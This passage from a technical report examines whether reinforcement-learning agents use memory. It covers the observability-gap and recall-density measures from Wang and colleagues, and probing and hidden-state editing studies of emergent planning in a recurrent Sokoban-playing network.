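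Wang and colleagues use these pairs to calculate two differences in average return:

$$\text{Observability Gap} = J_{\text{memory, full}} - J_{\text{memory, hidden}}$$

$$\text{Memory Bias} = J_{\text{memory, full}} - J_{\text{no memory, full}}$$

A small gap means the network loses little performance when information disappears from the screen. A negative bias means adding memory made the network worse at a game that doesn't require it. The average bias across all the games was negative for every memory design.

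The returns for two games in their easiest settings show why a designer's intentions are not enough. LRU is a recurrent design:

| Game | Network | Full picture | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| BattleShip | No memory | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| BattleShip | LRU | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| AutoEncode | No memory | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| AutoEncode | LRU | 0.26 | 0.27 |

In BattleShip, memory made up for nearly all the missing information. AutoEncode also requires memory for a perfect score, since the player has to add items to an unseen stack and retrieve them. The LRU network still did no better there than the one without memory, so an agent may not learn to use memory even when the task requires it.

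The gap can also reflect how well training went. In the hardest setting of BattleShip, the LRU network scored 0.47 with full information and 0.60 with some information hidden. A perfect player could not do worse with more information, so the difference must come from training.

To find out which past inputs affect a network, Wang and colleagues measure how much its estimates of future reward would change if the pixels of an earlier frame changed slightly. Let $G_t$ be this sensitivity to the frame at step $t$, added up over all pixels and actions. The share of the total that belongs to that frame is

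$$\frac{G_t}{\sum_i G_i}$$

The recall density is the average of these shares over many episodes. In a reactive network, the current frame has a share of 1 and every earlier frame has a share of 0. The memory networks relied on earlier frames even in the fully visible games, although a direct connection from the current frame to the policy allowed them to bypass memory.

One harmless explanation for this is that the policy already depends on its memory. Its future reward then depends on that memory too, so an accurate estimate of that reward should take the past into account. Wang and colleagues tested a related case by training a network to predict only the next reward, which depends only on the current state and action. In Cart Pole, earlier frames still affected its predictions.

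Recall density doesn't show whether the past changes the agent's choices, because an old frame could raise the estimates for all actions equally. In the tests with noisy frames, however, noise in one Cart Pole frame could still change the chosen action 100 steps later. Wang and colleagues also shuffled the first few frames of an episode without altering any of them, so the network's visual layers processed only images that could appear in normal play. The order alone changed the network's preferences among actions, which could only happen through memory.

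### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. The whole board is visible and the game is deterministic, so a reactive policy with enough computing power could play perfectly. But recurrent networks trained on Sokoban keep a useful plan for the rest of the level in their hidden states.

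Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network with three recurrent layers that it runs three times before each action. Its hidden state has the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers for each square. Bush and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from one square's numbers whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes predicted far better than probes given the board itself.

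To check that the agent used this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the hidden state to indicate that the agent would never use the short route and would set off along the long one. When the routes were for the agent itself, it took the long one and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. Random changes of similar size succeeded in about 30% of cases. When the routes were for a box the agent had to push, the alterations succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases and random changes in 4% to 32%.

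In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found similar plans on difficult standard levels. Their probe correctly predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. When they edited the hidden state to indicate a different direction for a box, the agent's action changed to match in 49% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they tried every alternative direction that would not obviously trap the box and counted a case as a success if any of them worked.

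The two teams disagree about how the network forms a plan. Bush and colleagues describe a search that works forward from boxes and backward from targets and abandons routes that fail. Taufeeque and colleagues found little evidence that the network compares complete alternatives, though they have low confidence in this negative result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines the mechanism in more detail, down to the small filters the network applies at each position on the board.

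A plan in the hidden state doesn't prove that the agent remembers anything, because the network could recompute it from the board at every step. Both teams also report evidence of plans in a ResNet, which has no recurrence.

Better evidence comes from "thinking steps", during which the agent repeatedly sees the same board and its actions have no effect. Six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the DRC's success rate by 4.7%, and the probes showed its plan becoming longer and more accurate. A reactive policy would gain nothing from these steps, so the network must have carried an unfinished plan from one step to the next.

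The agent also sometimes gains thinking time by walking in a circle without touching a box, though it receives a small penalty for doing so. A reactive policy that always gives the same action for the same board could never leave such a circle. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most circles began in the first five steps, and that giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles.

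During thinking steps, every observation since the start is identical, so the agent's next action depends only on the board and the number of steps it has had to work on it. By this report's definitions, a policy that depends only on the current observation and a clock is not memory-using, so this saved computation does not count as memory.

Walking in circles could differ from taking thinking steps, because the agent sees itself in other positions along the way. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each circle with the same number of thinking steps, and in at least 60% of levels the agent then made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps. In those levels, the agent apparently needed the time rather than anything it had seen while walking.

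Earlier boards could still matter in other situations. Suppose the agent can reach the same square in the same number of steps by two different paths, without moving a box. If it then pushes a box to one target after the first path and to another target after the second, its choice depends on what it saw earlier, so it is memory-using. This could happen when two plans are equally good, since Taufeeque and colleagues could make the agent commit to either plan by altering its hidden state.

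Even then, a Sokoban plan differs from the sign at the start of the corridor because the agent can rebuild the plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped steering the agent towards a worse plan, it usually formed a better one from the current board. A tester could check this by resetting the hidden state and then giving the agent several thinking steps. Its performance should recover in Sokoban, but in the corridor it could not work out which way the sign had pointed, however long it waited.
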